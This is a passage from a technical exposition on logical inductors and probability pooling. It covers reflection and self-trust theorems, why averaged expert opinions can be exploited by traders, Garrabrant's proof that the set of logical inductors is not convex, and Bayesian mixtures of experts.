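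The same holds for any claim $A$ and any evidence $e$:

$$P(A)=P(A\mid e)\,P(e)+P(A\mid\text{not }e)\,P(\text{not }e).$$

The first term on the right is the probability that $A$ and $e$ are both true, and the second is the probability that $A$ is true and $e$ is false. If the detective were certain that tomorrow's evidence would prove Scarlet guilty, they would already be certain of Scarlet's guilt today.

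This argument assumes that the detective will revise their probabilities by conditioning on the evidence and doesn't expect to make mistakes. Critics of van Fraassen's principle pointed to cases like Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. He had no reason to adopt in advance the opinions he expected to have while listening. Following the principle is therefore reasonable only for people who expect to change their minds for good reasons.

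Reflection restricts how beliefs change but doesn't require them to improve, so an agent can also satisfy it easily by never changing its beliefs. A frozen pool satisfies it this way because its price never moves, and so can't move predictably.

### An inductor's prices for sentences about its prices

Peano arithmetic can describe any computation, including the one that produces an inductor's prices. An inductor therefore has prices for sentences such as "the price of $\phi$ on day 500 is above 70 cents". It is not guaranteed to price any particular sentence of this kind correctly, but it learns patterns among them.

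The introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues applies to an efficiently computable sequence of sentences $\phi_n$ and a range of prices from $a_n$ to $b_n$. On day $n$, the price of the sentence "the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is between $a_n$ and $b_n$" is close to \$1 if that sentence is true and close to \$0 if it is false. The errors vanish as $n$ grows. The theorem excludes cases where the price of $\phi_n$ is within a small margin of either end of the range, but this margin can also shrink to zero.

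A trader enforces this by observing the price of $\phi_n$, which it doesn't have to calculate, and buying or selling the sentence about that price. The margin is needed because the trader's orders must change continuously as the price crosses the edge of the range.

A pool can fail this test because none of its experts knows the pooled price. Suppose two equally weighted experts give $\phi_n$ probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so a linear pool prices it at 75 cents. Neither expert knows the other's opinion, and both give "the pool's price for $\phi_n$ is above 70 cents" a probability of 0.5. The pool then sells this claim about its price for 50 cents, though anyone who looks at the price of $\phi_n$ can see that the claim is true. If the experts keep making this mistake about new sentences, a trader can gain 50 cents a share each time.

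The organisers could show the experts the pooled price before they answer. But their answers might then change that price, which is a problem for sentences that refer to their own price.

### Expected future prices

Comparing today's price with an expected future price requires a definition of expectation that works for an inductor. For an unknown quantity $X$ between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues divide the range into $k$ steps and average the prices of the sentences "$X$ is above 0", "$X$ is above $1/k$", "$X$ is above $2/k$" and so on. If $k$ is 100 and the market gives probability 1 to $X$ being 0.74, the first 74 sentences cost \$1 and the other 26 cost nothing, so the expectation is 0.74. The usual formula, which multiplies each possible value by its probability and adds the results, could exceed 1 if the market's prices didn't yet rule out $X$ having more than one value.

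Writing $E_n$ for the expectation on day $n$, with $k=n$, the theorem on no expected net update says that

$$P_n(\phi_n)\approx E_n\bigl(\text{the price of }\phi_n\text{ on day }f(n)\bigr),$$

where the gap tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Here $f(n)$ is any later day that a program can calculate in time polynomial in $f(n)$.

Suppose instead that $\phi_n$ costs 74 cents but its expected price on day $f(n)$ is 50 cents. A trader can buy a bundle of small amounts of the sentences "the later price is above 0", "the later price is above $1/n$" and so on. The bundle costs 50 cents and pays whatever the later price is, apart from rounding. The trader also sells a share of $\phi_n$ for 74 cents. By day $f(n)$ the inductor prices the bundle correctly, so the bundle and the share cost about the same. The trader then sells the bundle, buys back the share and keeps about 24 cents, whether or not $\phi_n$ is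 true.

The theorem applies whatever causes an inductor's prices to change, whether the database releases a new proof or the inductor has had more time to calculate. Neither can keep moving prices in a predictable direction forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a conditional result, which they call self-trust and which is closer to van Fraassen's original principle. Roughly, it says that

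$$P_{\text{now}}(\phi\mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p)\gtrsim p.$$

A logical inductor may price a sentence at 10 cents today, but conditional on its own later price being above 95 cents, it prices the sentence at about 95 cents or more.

The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold at $p$ with a gradual one. Let $\alpha_n$ be 0 if the later price is at most $p_n$ and 1 if it exceeds $p_n$ by at least a small margin, with a straight line in between. If $\phi_n$ counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, then

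$$E_n(\phi_n\cdot\alpha_n)\gtrsim p_n\cdot E_n(\alpha_n).$$

A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day $f(n)$ is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so its probability given such a price should be 0, not 0.5. An inductor learns to assign the sentence a very low probability given that the later price is exactly 50 cents, but roughly 0.5 given only that the price is extremely close to 50 cents.

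A logical inductor's prices can still be unreliable on a given day, as Ulysses's judgment was when he heard the Sirens, because its guarantees concern only the long run. But if its prices were predictably wrong on infinitely many days, traders could exploit it, and it would not be a logical inductor.

### How averaging breaks reflection

Suppose two experts with equal weights are about to learn whether $e$ is true, and both condition on what they learn. They give these probabilities:

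| | $e$ | $A$, if $e$ is true | $A$, if $e$ is false | $A$ today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Both experts satisfy reflection. For Expert 1, $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$, and the calculation for Expert 2 gives the same result. The pool's price for $A$ is 74 cents today and will be 50 cents tomorrow, whichever way $e$ turns out.

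The reason is that the pool still weights the experts equally after the truth of $e$ is known. If $e$ is true, Expert 1 expected it and Expert 2 was surprised. Someone who treated the pooled probabilities as their own and conditioned them on $e$ would give Expert 1 four times as much weight as Expert 2, and the price would stay at $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$.

A trader can sell a share of $A$ for 74 cents today and buy it back for 50 cents tomorrow. In the meantime, it can be down at most 26 cents, in the plausible worlds where $A$ is true. If the same situation arises repeatedly with new sentences, the trader can exploit the pool by taking the cases one at a time and gaining 24 cents from each.

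With two experts, the gap between today's price and the pool's own expectation of tomorrow's price is

$$w_1w_2\,\bigl(P_1(e)-P_2(e)\bigr)\,(d_1-d_2),\qquad d_i=P_i(A\mid e)-P_i(A\mid\text{not }e).$$

In the example this is $0.25\times0.6\times1.6=0.24$. The gap disappears if the experts agree on how probable $e$ is, if they agree on how much difference $e$ makes to $A$, or if one expert has all the weight.

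With other weights, the trader may need a second bet to be sure of a profit. If Expert 1 has 90% of the weight, the price of $A$ will rise to 82 cents if $e$ is true and fall to 18 cents if it isn't. The trader sells one share of $A$ and buys 0.64 of a share of $e$ at 74 cents a share. It then gains about 8.6 cents either way.

The sure profit comes from averaging the two experts' probabilities. Each expert's probabilities in a single case are coherent, so nobody can be sure of making money from either expert alone. One objection is that the experts disagree about how $e$ bears on $A$, and experience with many similar cases would show which of them was right. Experts who learned from those cases would come to agree, and the trader's profits would stop, but the experts would have done the learning, and the average would only reflect what they had learned.

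In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) show how this could cost a company money. The board of Acme Corp has two equal factions. One gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other reverses these probabilities. Everyone agrees that the two outcomes are independent, and the board bets according to its members' average probabilities.

A stockbroker offers a bet that costs \$20,000 and pays \$37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both factions give this a probability of 5/9, so the board expects to gain about \$560 and accepts. A year later the anvil factory fails. The broker then offers a bet that costs \$18,000 and pays \$37,000 if the balloon factory also fails. The average probability of that is 1/2, so the board expects to gain \$500 and accepts again. It has now paid \$38,000 for two bets, and exactly one of them will pay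 \$37,000, so it loses \$1,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have offered a bet at the same price that the balloon factory would succeed too, and the board would have lost the same amount. The board would lose this money even if she had explained the plan beforehand. The plan wouldn't guarantee her a profit from any member betting alone, because each member would turn down the second bet in one of the two cases.

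This happens because averaging and then conditioning gives a different answer from conditioning and then averaging. Russell and colleagues prove that the two orders always agree for a weighted average only if it gives one person all the weight. The sentence-wise logarithmic pool has the same problem in the first example. Its price for $A$ is 74 cents today. Tomorrow the experts' odds will be 9 and 1/9, which have a geometric mean of 1, so the price will again fall to 50 cents.

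### What the joint logarithmic pool gets right

The joint logarithmic pool avoids this loss. With the same two experts, it gives these probabilities for the four possibilities:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Geometric mean | Joint logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $e$ | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| $A$ and not $e$ | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Not $A$, and $e$ | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
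| Neither | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The pool's price for $A$ is therefore 50 cents today and 50 cents tomorrow, whether $e$ is true or false.

This follows from external Bayesianity, which Albert Madansky proposed in 1964. Dietrich and List represent a piece of evidence by a likelihood function $L$, which gives each possibility $\omega$ a number for how probable the evidence would be if $\omega$ were true. To update, an expert multiplies $P_i(\omega)$ by $L(\omega)$ and rescales. If every expert does this before pooling, the product of their weighted probabilities becomes

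$$\prod_i\bigl(P_i(\omega)L(\omega)\bigr)^{w_i}=L(\omega)^{w_1+\dots+w_k}\prod_iP_i(\omega)^{w_i}=L(\omega)\prod_iP_i(\omega)^{w_i},$$

because the weights sum to 1. Pooling first and multiplying by $L$ afterwards gives the same result. The pool therefore updates as a single Bayesian would, and the argument about the detective applies to it.

Dietrich and List give a practical reason for wanting this property. Without it, someone who holds relevant information can influence the group's opinion by choosing whether to release it before or after pooling.

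The drawback is that the pool prices $A$ at 50 cents when both experts give it a probability of 0.74. Russell and colleagues think it would be strange for a group to take a bet that every member considers bad, and a group using this pool would sell shares of $A$ for 60 cents although both experts value them at 74 cents. On the other hand, the experts agree about $A$ for opposite reasons. Expert 1 expects $e$ to be true and thinks this favours $A$, while Expert 2 expects $e$ to be false and thinks that favours $A$. Since they disagree about both steps of the argument, their agreement on 0.74 looks like a coincidence, and it may be reasonable for a pool not to preserve it.

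Some such cost is unavoidable. Russell and colleagues prove that no rule for pooling coherent opinions on three or more possibilities can commute with conditioning, treat all members alike, treat all possibilities alike, and keep the members' shared probability for an event whenever they agree on it. (This last condition is stronger than unanimity preservation, which applies only when the members agree on everything.)

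A numerical example shows the conflict. One person gives three possibilities the probabilities 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and another gives them 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. The group must give the third possibility 1/6, since both people do, and by symmetry it must give the other two 5/12 each. The group's ratio of the first probability to the third is then 2.5. If everyone learns that the second is false, this ratio stays at 2.5, while the two people's ratios are 4 and 1.

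Now suppose the two people had started with 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and with 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. The same steps give the group a ratio of 5/8 when the people's ratios are 1/4 and 1. But this is the earlier case with the first and third possibilities exchanged. The group's ratio was 2.5 there, so it should be 1/2.5, or 2/5, here.

The joint pool's protection also depends on how its organisers divide the possibilities. If they list only "$A$" and "not $A$", the pool's price for $A$ is 74 cents today and falls to 50 cents when the experts learn about $e$. The organisers need to include $e$ in the list before anybody observes it.

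Another option is to keep a range of probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew describe pools that turn opinions of 20% and 40% into the interval from 20% to 40%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana report in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* that such a pool commutes with ordinary conditioning and some other methods of updating, and that no pool that returns single numbers is as versatile. In the example, such a pool gives $A$ exactly 0.74 today and the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9 tomorrow, whatever the experts learn about $e$. This replaces the predictable fall to 0.5 with a predictable loss of precision. The pool also doesn't produce a market, which needs one price for each sentence.

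### Private evidence and further calculation

External Bayesianity covers only evidence that every expert receives and interprets through the same likelihoods. Suppose two equally weighted experts start at 0.5, and one sees the result of a private test that multiplies the odds of $A$ by 9 or by 1/9. The joint logarithmic pool moves to 0.75 or 0.25. If the expert publishes the result the next day and the other accepts it, the pool moves to 0.9 or 0.1. A trader who knows about the planned publication can buy at 75 cents or sell at 25 cents and gain 15 cents a share for certain.

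For private evidence, Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the experts' probabilities without taking a root. They replace external Bayesianity with the requirement that the result be the same whether one expert updates on some evidence before pooling or the whole group updates on it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative pools, which may include a fixed starting distribution as an extra factor, meet this requirement.

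In the example, the simplest multiplicative pool correctly moves straight to 0.9 after a favourable private test. But when the expert publishes the result, both experts have odds of 9, and the pool multiplies them to get 81, or a probability of about 0.99. This counts one test twice, as extremising does when two experts read the same label.

A more basic problem is that updating on a calculation's result changes nothing, because the result is the same in every logically possible world and so has the same likelihood in all of them. Using plausible worlds instead avoids this, since some of them have the wrong result until the database contains a proof. A new theorem is then shared evidence that rules out some worlds. If all the experts condition on it, a joint pool over a fixed, finite list of possibilities handles it correctly.

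But experts also change their minds by thinking longer about what they already know. Each expert $i$ then multiplies their probabilities by their own factor $L_i$ instead of a shared $L$, and the pool multiplies its probabilities by the weighted geometric mean of these factors. External Bayesianity does not restrict what the factors can be.

Suppose, for example, that a program supplies an endless list of theorems. Every expert gives each new theorem a probability of 0.5, calculates for ten days, and then gives it 0.9. Linear and logarithmic pools preserve unanimity, so their prices rise from 50 to 90 cents every time. A trader can profit by buying a share in each theorem when it is new and selling it ten days later. The theorem on no expected net update rules out this pattern for a logical inductor. If its prices after ten days were always about 90 cents, its prices for new theorems would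 eventually be about 90 cents too.

### Sentences about their own price

Gödel's technique for constructing self-referring sentences also produces, for each day $n$, a sentence $\chi_n$ that reads "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents". If the market prices $\chi_n$ below 50 cents on day $n$, the sentence is true and worth \$1. At any other price, it is false and worth nothing, so no price is correct.

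Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's price for $\chi_n$ on day $n$ tends to 50 cents. If the price were below 49 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy shares on those days that were certain to be worth \$1. If it were above 51 cents infinitely often, a trader could sell shares that were certain to be worthless. The same argument works for any margin, so the price must approach 50 cents.

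For a threshold of 80 cents, the price tends to 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks what probability you give the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow." If you become confident that the claim is true, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you become confident that it is false, you have a reason to believe it. Your probability therefore ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will read it as below 80%.

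An inductor's price for the 80-cent version is sometimes slightly below the threshold and sometimes at or above it, so some of the sentences are true and others are false. The theorem on recurring unbiasedness implies that the fraction that are true keeps returning to about 80%.

A pool that always prices $\chi_n$ at 30 cents makes it true every day and loses 70 cents on each share it sells. At a constant 45 cents, the pool loses 55 cents a share. At exactly 50 cents, every $\chi_n$ is false, so a trader can sell one share a day and gain 50 cents each time. The pooling formula has no step that adjusts the price for its effect on the sentence, whereas an inductor's algorithm searches each day for prices that take the traders' reactions into account. The inductor's price ends up near 50 cents, but it doesn't stay predictably on one side of the threshold.

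Adding an inductor to the pool may not solve the problem. Suppose a linear pool gives half its weight to an inductor and half to an expert who always gives a price of 20 cents to the sentence "the pool's price for this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents". The pool's price is 10 cents plus half the inductor's price, so the sentence is true exactly when the inductor's price is below 80 cents. The inductor's price therefore tends to 80 cents and the pool's to 50 cents.

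A trader can exploit the pool's price of about 50 cents, even though an inductor's own price for $\chi_n$ also tends to 50 cents. About 80% of the pool's sentences are true, at least on days spaced widely enough for somebody to check each one before the next. A trader that buys one share at a time on those days pays about 50 cents for a share worth about 80 cents on average, so it gains about 30 cents a share.

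## Pools made up of logical inductors

Including one logical inductor doesn't protect a linear pool from its other experts' mistakes. Sam Eisenstat asked whether averaging two logical inductors over the same deductive process, with fixed rational weights, always produces another logical inductor. Scott Garrabrant showed that it doesn't in the forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* (27 September 2016).

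### An exploitable average

Garrabrant's counterexample is an equally weighted average of two inductors over Peano arithmetic, $P$ and $Q$. The proof goes as follows:

1. Let $P$ be any logical inductor. For each day $n$, let $\chi_n$ be the self-referring sentence "$P$'s price for this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents". As with other sentences of this kind, $P$'s price for $\chi_n$ on day $n$ tends to 50 cents.
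2. Anyone can find out whether $\chi_n$ is true by running $P$ up to day $n$. Let $f(n)$ be the time this takes, which may be enormous.
3. Build $Q$ with the usual algorithm, but make it counter all traders that run in time polynomial in $f(n)$, not just those that run in time polynomial in $n$. These include every efficiently computable trader, so $Q$ is also a logical inductor in the ordinary sense.
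4. Some of the traders that $Q$ resists have time to work out whether $\chi_n$ is true before they trade. They would exploit $Q$ if it kept mispricing these sentences, so $Q$'s price for $\chi_n$ on day $n$ gets ever closer to \$1 when $\chi_n$ is true and to \$0 when it is false.
5. The average price therefore gets ever closer to 75 cents when $\chi_n$ is true and to 25 cents when it is false.

| | $P$ | $Q$ | Average | Trader | Gain per share |
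|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\chi_n$ is true | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | buys | 0.25 |
| $\chi_n$ is false | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | sells | 0.25 |

The trader buys a share when the average price is near 75 cents or sells one when it is near 25 cents, waits until the database settles the sentence, and then does the same with a later sentence. It doesn't have to run $P$, because it can tell from the average price whether $\chi_n$ is true. It may lose money early on, while the prices are still far from these values, but only a finite number of times. After that it gains about 25 cents per cycle and never has much more than 75 cents at risk.

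Both inductors price these sentences as well as their guarantees require, but their average is underconfident, as Ranjan and Gneiting proved for calibrated forecasts in general. Other fixed weights also fail. If $Q$ has weight $w$, the pool's price tends to $(1+w)/2$ or $(1-w)/2$, and the trader gains about $(1-w)/2$ per share. Giving $Q$ 99% of the weight reduces the gain to half a cent per share, but the trader's total gain still grows without limit.

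The proof needs one inductor to be much stronger than the other. Garrabrant had shown a day earlier, in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, that every inductor has stronger ones inside it. Even traders that take exponential time in $n$ can't exploit the sequence of $P$'s prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (day $2^{2^n}$ for each $n$). If such a trader could, a polynomial-time trader could copy its $n$-th set of orders on day $2^{2^n}$ and do nothing on other days, because time exponential in $n$ is less than polynomial in $2^{2^n}$. This second trader would exploit $P$, which is impossible. The selected prices can't simply replace $Q$ in the counterexample, though, because they form an inductor over the database as it stands on those much later days.

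### Which guarantees survive averaging

Garrabrant's post covers only exploitation. The other answers below follow from theorems that Garrabrant and colleagues proved about single inductors, but are not themselves published results. These answers apply to linear pools with fixed weights, and "no" means that the guarantee fails for some pair of inductors.

| Guarantee | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
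| Prices converge | Yes | An average of convergent prices converges |
| Limiting prices are coherent | Yes | An average of coherent distributions is coherent |
| Non-dogmatism | Yes | Each inductor keeps the pool's price away from 0 and 1 |
| Timely belief in theorems listed without looking at prices | Yes | Every inductor's price tends to \$1 |
| Correct frequencies for sequences that look random even given all the inductors' prices | Yes | Every inductor's price tends to the same frequency |
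| No bias on widely spaced sentences chosen without looking at prices | Yes | The pool's bias is the average of the inductors' biases |
| Calibration | No | Nearly all the $\chi_n$ priced near 75 cents are true |
| No bias on sentences chosen by price | No | True $\chi_n$ are underpriced by 25 cents |
| Introspection | No | The pool misprices claims about its own prices |
| Self-trust | No | The weights don't change when evidence arrives |
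| Protection from exploitation | No | Garrabrant's trader |

Whether the pool looks biased depends on whether the sentences are chosen using its prices. Suppose somebody picks, each day, whichever of $\chi_n$ and "not $\chi_n$" has the higher price in the pool. From some day on, every sentence they pick is a theorem, yet the pool keeps pricing these sentences at about 75 cents. If they instead ignored the prices and checked the $\chi_n$ at widely spaced intervals, they would find no bias, because about half the sentences are true and the errors in the two directions cancel.

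Introspection fails on the sentence "the pool's price for $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is above 60 cents". From some day on, this sentence has the same truth value as $\chi_n$, and for each $n$ Peano arithmetic can prove that they match through a computation that runs both inductors. Each inductor therefore learns to give the two sentences about the same price. As a result, the pool prices the claim about its own price at 75 cents when it is true and 25 cents when it is false, although anyone can tell which by looking at the pool's price for $\chi_n$.

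### Inductors that never agree

The example for self-trust needs two inductors that permanently disagree about a sentence $\psi$ the theory can neither prove nor refute. For any rational number strictly between 0 and 1, one can build an inductor whose price for $\psi$ converges to that number.

To make the price of $\psi$ settle at 20 cents, we can add one more trader to those that the algorithm counters. The new trader buys $\psi$ whenever it costs less than 20 cents and sells it whenever it costs more. The algorithm keeps the combined gains of all the traders bounded, and the others have limited budgets, so the new trader's gains are bounded too. If the price settled at 15 cents, the new trader would keep buying and gain without limit in the plausible worlds where $\psi$ is true. If the price settled at 25 cents, it would keep selling and gain without limit in the plausible worlds where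 $\psi$ is false. The price must therefore settle at 20 cents.

The market is still a logical inductor, because the new trader can't lose much to the others. For somebody who gives $\psi$ a 20% chance, each of its trades has an expected gain of at least zero. So if its gains never exceed $L$ dollars in any plausible world, its losses never exceed $4L$ dollars.

The same method can make the prices of a finite list of mutually exclusive possibilities settle at any positive rational numbers that sum to 1, provided the theory leaves each possibility open and one of them must be true. So for any coherent distribution and any finite list of sentences, some inductor has limiting prices on those sentences that are as close to the distribution as one likes. This means that the limits of logical inductors are dense among coherent distributions under pointwise convergence.

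This leaves open whether an average's limiting prices are exactly those of some other inductor, even though the average is exploitable. Eisenstat asked in the comments on Garrabrant's post whether the set of inductors' limits is convex. A commenter replied with a short proof that it isn't, crediting conversations with Garrabrant and Michael Dennis. Every inductor is a program, so there are only countably many inductors. But two inductors that disagree about $\psi$ in the limit have uncountably many weighted averages, each with a different limiting price for $\psi$, so most of these limits belong to no inductor. This argument doesn't cover equal weights, or any others that a program can compute, and the commenter calls that case the interesting question.

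### Self-trust

Suppose $P$'s price for $\psi$ settles at 20 cents and $Q$'s at 80 cents, where $P$ and $Q$ are otherwise built as in Garrabrant's proof. An equally weighted pool then prices the sentence "$\psi$ and $\chi_n$" as follows, apart from vanishing errors:

| | Pool's price on day $n$ | Pool's expectation on day $n$ of its later price |
|---|---|---|
| $\chi_n$ is true | between 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.375 |
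| $\chi_n$ is false | between 0 and 0.10 | 0.125 |

$Q$ already prices $\chi_n$ correctly on day $n$, so its price for "$\psi$ and $\chi_n$" is 80 cents if $\chi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. $P$'s price is between 0 and 20 cents, since it can't be higher than $P$'s price for $\psi$. Averaging the two gives the first column.

The later price is taken on a day long after the database has settled $\chi_n$. If $\chi_n$ is true, "$\psi$ and $\chi_n$" is equivalent to $\psi$, which the pool prices at 50 cents. If $\chi_n$ is false, the price of "$\psi$ and $\chi_n$" falls to 0. Both inductors learn this pattern, so the pool's expectation of the later price is half its price for $\chi_n$, which is 37.5 cents when $\chi_n$ is priced at 75 cents and 12.5 cents when it is priced at 25. The price on day $n$ always differs from this expectation by at least 2.5 cents, whereas for a single inductor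 the gap would tend to 0.

Conditional self-trust fails on the days when $\chi_n$ is false. The pool then prices $\chi_n$ at 25 cents and "$\psi$ and $\chi_n$" at most at 10 cents, so its conditional probability for $\psi$ given $\chi_n$ is at most 0.4. Self-trust would require this conditional probability to be about 0.5 or more, because $\chi_n$ is true exactly when the later price of "$\psi$ and $\chi_n$" will be about 50 cents.

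The pool's 25 cents for $\chi_n$ comes entirely from $P$, which also has the low price for $\psi$. If $\chi_n$ turned out to be true, the pool would still give half the weight to $Q$, even though $Q$'s price for $\chi_n$ was close to zero. The Acme board lost its money because of this same fault, which remains even when every expert is a logical inductor.

### Logarithmic pools of inductors

The sentence-wise logarithmic pool's prices for Garrabrant's sentences become correct in the limit. On day $n$, $P$'s odds for $\chi_n$ tend to 1, while $Q$'s grow without limit if $\chi_n$ is true and shrink towards 0 if it is false. The pooled odds behave like $Q$'s, so the pool's price also approaches \$1 or \$0, but more slowly. For example, when $Q$ prices a true sentence at 99 cents, the pooled odds are about $\sqrt{99}$, which gives a price of about 91 cents.

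This works only because $Q$ becomes certain. Let $\theta_n$ be the sentence "either $P$'s price for this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents or a certain digit of π is a 7, but not both". Suppose the digit comes so late in π that no trader that $Q$ resists can predict it. If $P$'s price is below 50 cents, $\theta_n$ is true unless the digit is a 7, so about 90% of such sentences are true. If the price is 50 cents or more, only about 10% are. $P$'s price again tends to 50 cents, because traders would profit from any lasting gap on either side. $Q$ can learn which case applies but not the digit, so its price is about 90 cents in the first case and 10 cents in the second.

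The logarithmic pool then prices $\theta_n$ at about 75 or 25 cents. A trader that buys at the higher price, sells at the lower one, and waits for each sentence to be settled gains an average of 15 cents a share. The linear pool's prices are 70 and 30 cents, so the same trader gains an average of 20 cents a share from it.

The logarithmic pool also loses a guarantee that the linear pool keeps. Peano arithmetic leaves some sentence $\alpha$ undecided, and it would still leave some sentence $\beta$ undecided if "not $\alpha$" were added as an axiom. Exactly one of "$\alpha$", "$\beta$ but not $\alpha$" and "neither" is true, and the theory can't rule out any of them. Adding traders as above can produce one inductor whose prices for the three settle at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another whose prices settle at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. As with the two coherent experts who had these numbers, the sentence-wise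 logarithmic pool gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so its limiting prices sum to 0.9 and the same arbitrage exploits it.

The joint logarithmic pool rescales its prices, so they would sum to 1 here, but the price of a sentence might keep changing as the pool covers more sentences. Whether this can happen with inductors' limiting prices depends on an open question in the post *universal inductors*. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits and starts with no axioms. As *what are universal inductors again* explains, one can turn it into a logical inductor for any theory by letting bits stand for sentences and conditioning on the bits that stand for proven theorems.

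The open question is whether the limits of two universal inductors always *dominate* each other, meaning that for some fixed fraction, perhaps 1%, each gives every finite string of bits at least that fraction of the other's probability. If they do, an equally weighted joint pool of their limiting probabilities must converge. Dividing the possibilities more finely can only lower the sum of the geometric means, but with a fraction of 1% the sum can't fall below $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$. The parts of the sum that belong to a sentence and to its negation must both level off above 0, so the pool's price for the sentence converges. Without such a bound, this argument fails, and the price might alternate forever, as it did for the two experts who disagreed about the $c$'s.

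### Inductors that can see each other's prices

One commenter on Garrabrant's post noted that it uses "logical inductors of distinctly different strengths" and proposed a fairer test. The commenter asked whether weighted averages of $P$ and $Q$ are logical inductors if neither market is exploitable even when the traders against each can also see the other's prices. Nobody answered this in the comments. Another reply describes a restricted class of traders for which, with fixed weights on the traders, there is a natural convex set of forecasters, but this doesn't settle the question for logical inductors in general.

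Garrabrant's pair fails the new condition. $Q$'s price for $\chi_n$ reveals whether the sentence is true, so a trader that could see this price could gain about 50 cents a share by trading with $P$.

No similar pair can meet the condition, because inductors that resist traders with access to both sets of prices must come to agree about sentences that the theory settles. This isn't a published theorem, but there is a short argument for it. Suppose that, in an efficiently computable sequence of such sentences, $Q$'s price for the $n$-th sentence on day $n$ is at least 10 cents above $P$'s infinitely often. Give two traders \$1 each. When the gap appears, one buys shares from $P$ and the other sells shares to $Q$, each trading a number of shares equal to 5% of its current wealth in dollars. They wait until the database settles the sentence, and then repeat. If $p$ and $q$ are the two prices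 and $T$ is 1 or 0 according to whether the sentence is true, each round multiplies the product of their fortunes by

$$\bigl(1+0.05(T-p)\bigr)\bigl(1+0.05(q-T)\bigr),$$

which is always more than 1.002 when $q-p\ge0.1$. The product therefore grows without limit, so at least one of the fortunes has no upper bound. Neither can fall below 0, because each trader risks at most 5% of its wealth at a time. At least one trader therefore exploits its market, which contradicts the assumption. (The full argument also has to make the orders vary continuously with the gap.)

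This rules out Garrabrant's counterexample and the example against self-trust, since both need $P$ and $Q$ to disagree about $\chi_n$. It doesn't show that the average is safe, because the two inductors can still disagree about undecidable sentences.

The most direct attempt at a proof takes a trader that exploits the average and places its orders in both markets. The two copies' combined gains are always twice the original trader's, so at least one copy must gain without limit. But that copy might also lose without limit at other times or in other plausible worlds, while the other copy's gains cover the losses. It would then not exploit its own market, and there would be no contradiction.

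## Replacing fixed weights and a fixed list of experts

In a fixed opinion pool, the weights never change, the list of experts is short, every expert must price every sentence, and nobody can object to the pooled price without offering their own probability. Lifting these restrictions one at a time shows which failures each one causes.

### Weights that follow performance

The simplest change is to give more weight to experts who turn out to be right. Suppose the experts assign a probability to one sentence at a time, the pool reports their weighted average $p=\sum_i w_ip_i$, and the database settles the sentence before the next one comes up. The pool then multiplies expert $i$'s weight by $p_i/p$ if the sentence is true and by $(1-p_i)/(1-p)$ if it is false. The new weights still sum to 1. This is Bayes' theorem, with $w_i$ as the probability that expert $i$ is the one to believe, and statisticians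 call the result a *Bayesian mixture*.

Suppose three experts start with equal weights and price a series of true sentences. The first always says 0.99 and the other two always say 0.5. With fixed weights, the price would stay at about 0.66. The mixture does better:

| True sentences so far | First expert's weight | Price of the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.663 |
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.744 |
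| 2 | 0.662 | 0.824 |
| 5 | 0.938 | 0.960 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

A betting market can do the same calculation without anyone setting the weights. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, consider gamblers who follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. If the price is $p$, a gambler who believes $p_i>p$ bets a fraction $(p_i-p)/(1-p)$ of their wealth on the event, and one who believes $p_i<p$ bets a fraction $(p-p_i)/p$ against it. The price at which these bets balance is the average of the gamblers' probabilities, weighted by wealth. When the bets pay out, each gambler's wealth is multiplied by the factor that Bayes' theorem prescribes.

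In the example, the first expert bets 97% of their wealth on the first sentence. If the three experts own \$1 between them, the first expert's share rises from 33 cents to 50 cents if the sentence is true and falls to 1 cent if it is false.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a short proof that the mixture can't do much worse than its best expert. They measure errors by log loss, which is $-\ln p$ for a true sentence and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a false one. Let $L$ be the mixture's total loss after some number of rounds and $L_i$ expert $i$'s. Multiplying together all the changes to expert $i$'s weight gives a final weight of $w_ie^{L-L_i}$, where $w_i$ is the starting weight. No weight can exceed 1, so

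$$L\le L_i+\ln\frac1{w_i}.$$

This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the mixture fail. With three equally weighted experts, the extra loss is at most $\ln3\approx1.10$, however many sentences there are. After the five true sentences in the table, the first expert's total loss is 0.05 and the mixture's is 1.09, so the gap between them can grow by at most another 0.06. The fixed pool's total loss is 2.05, and the gap between it and the first expert grows by 0.40 with every further true sentence.

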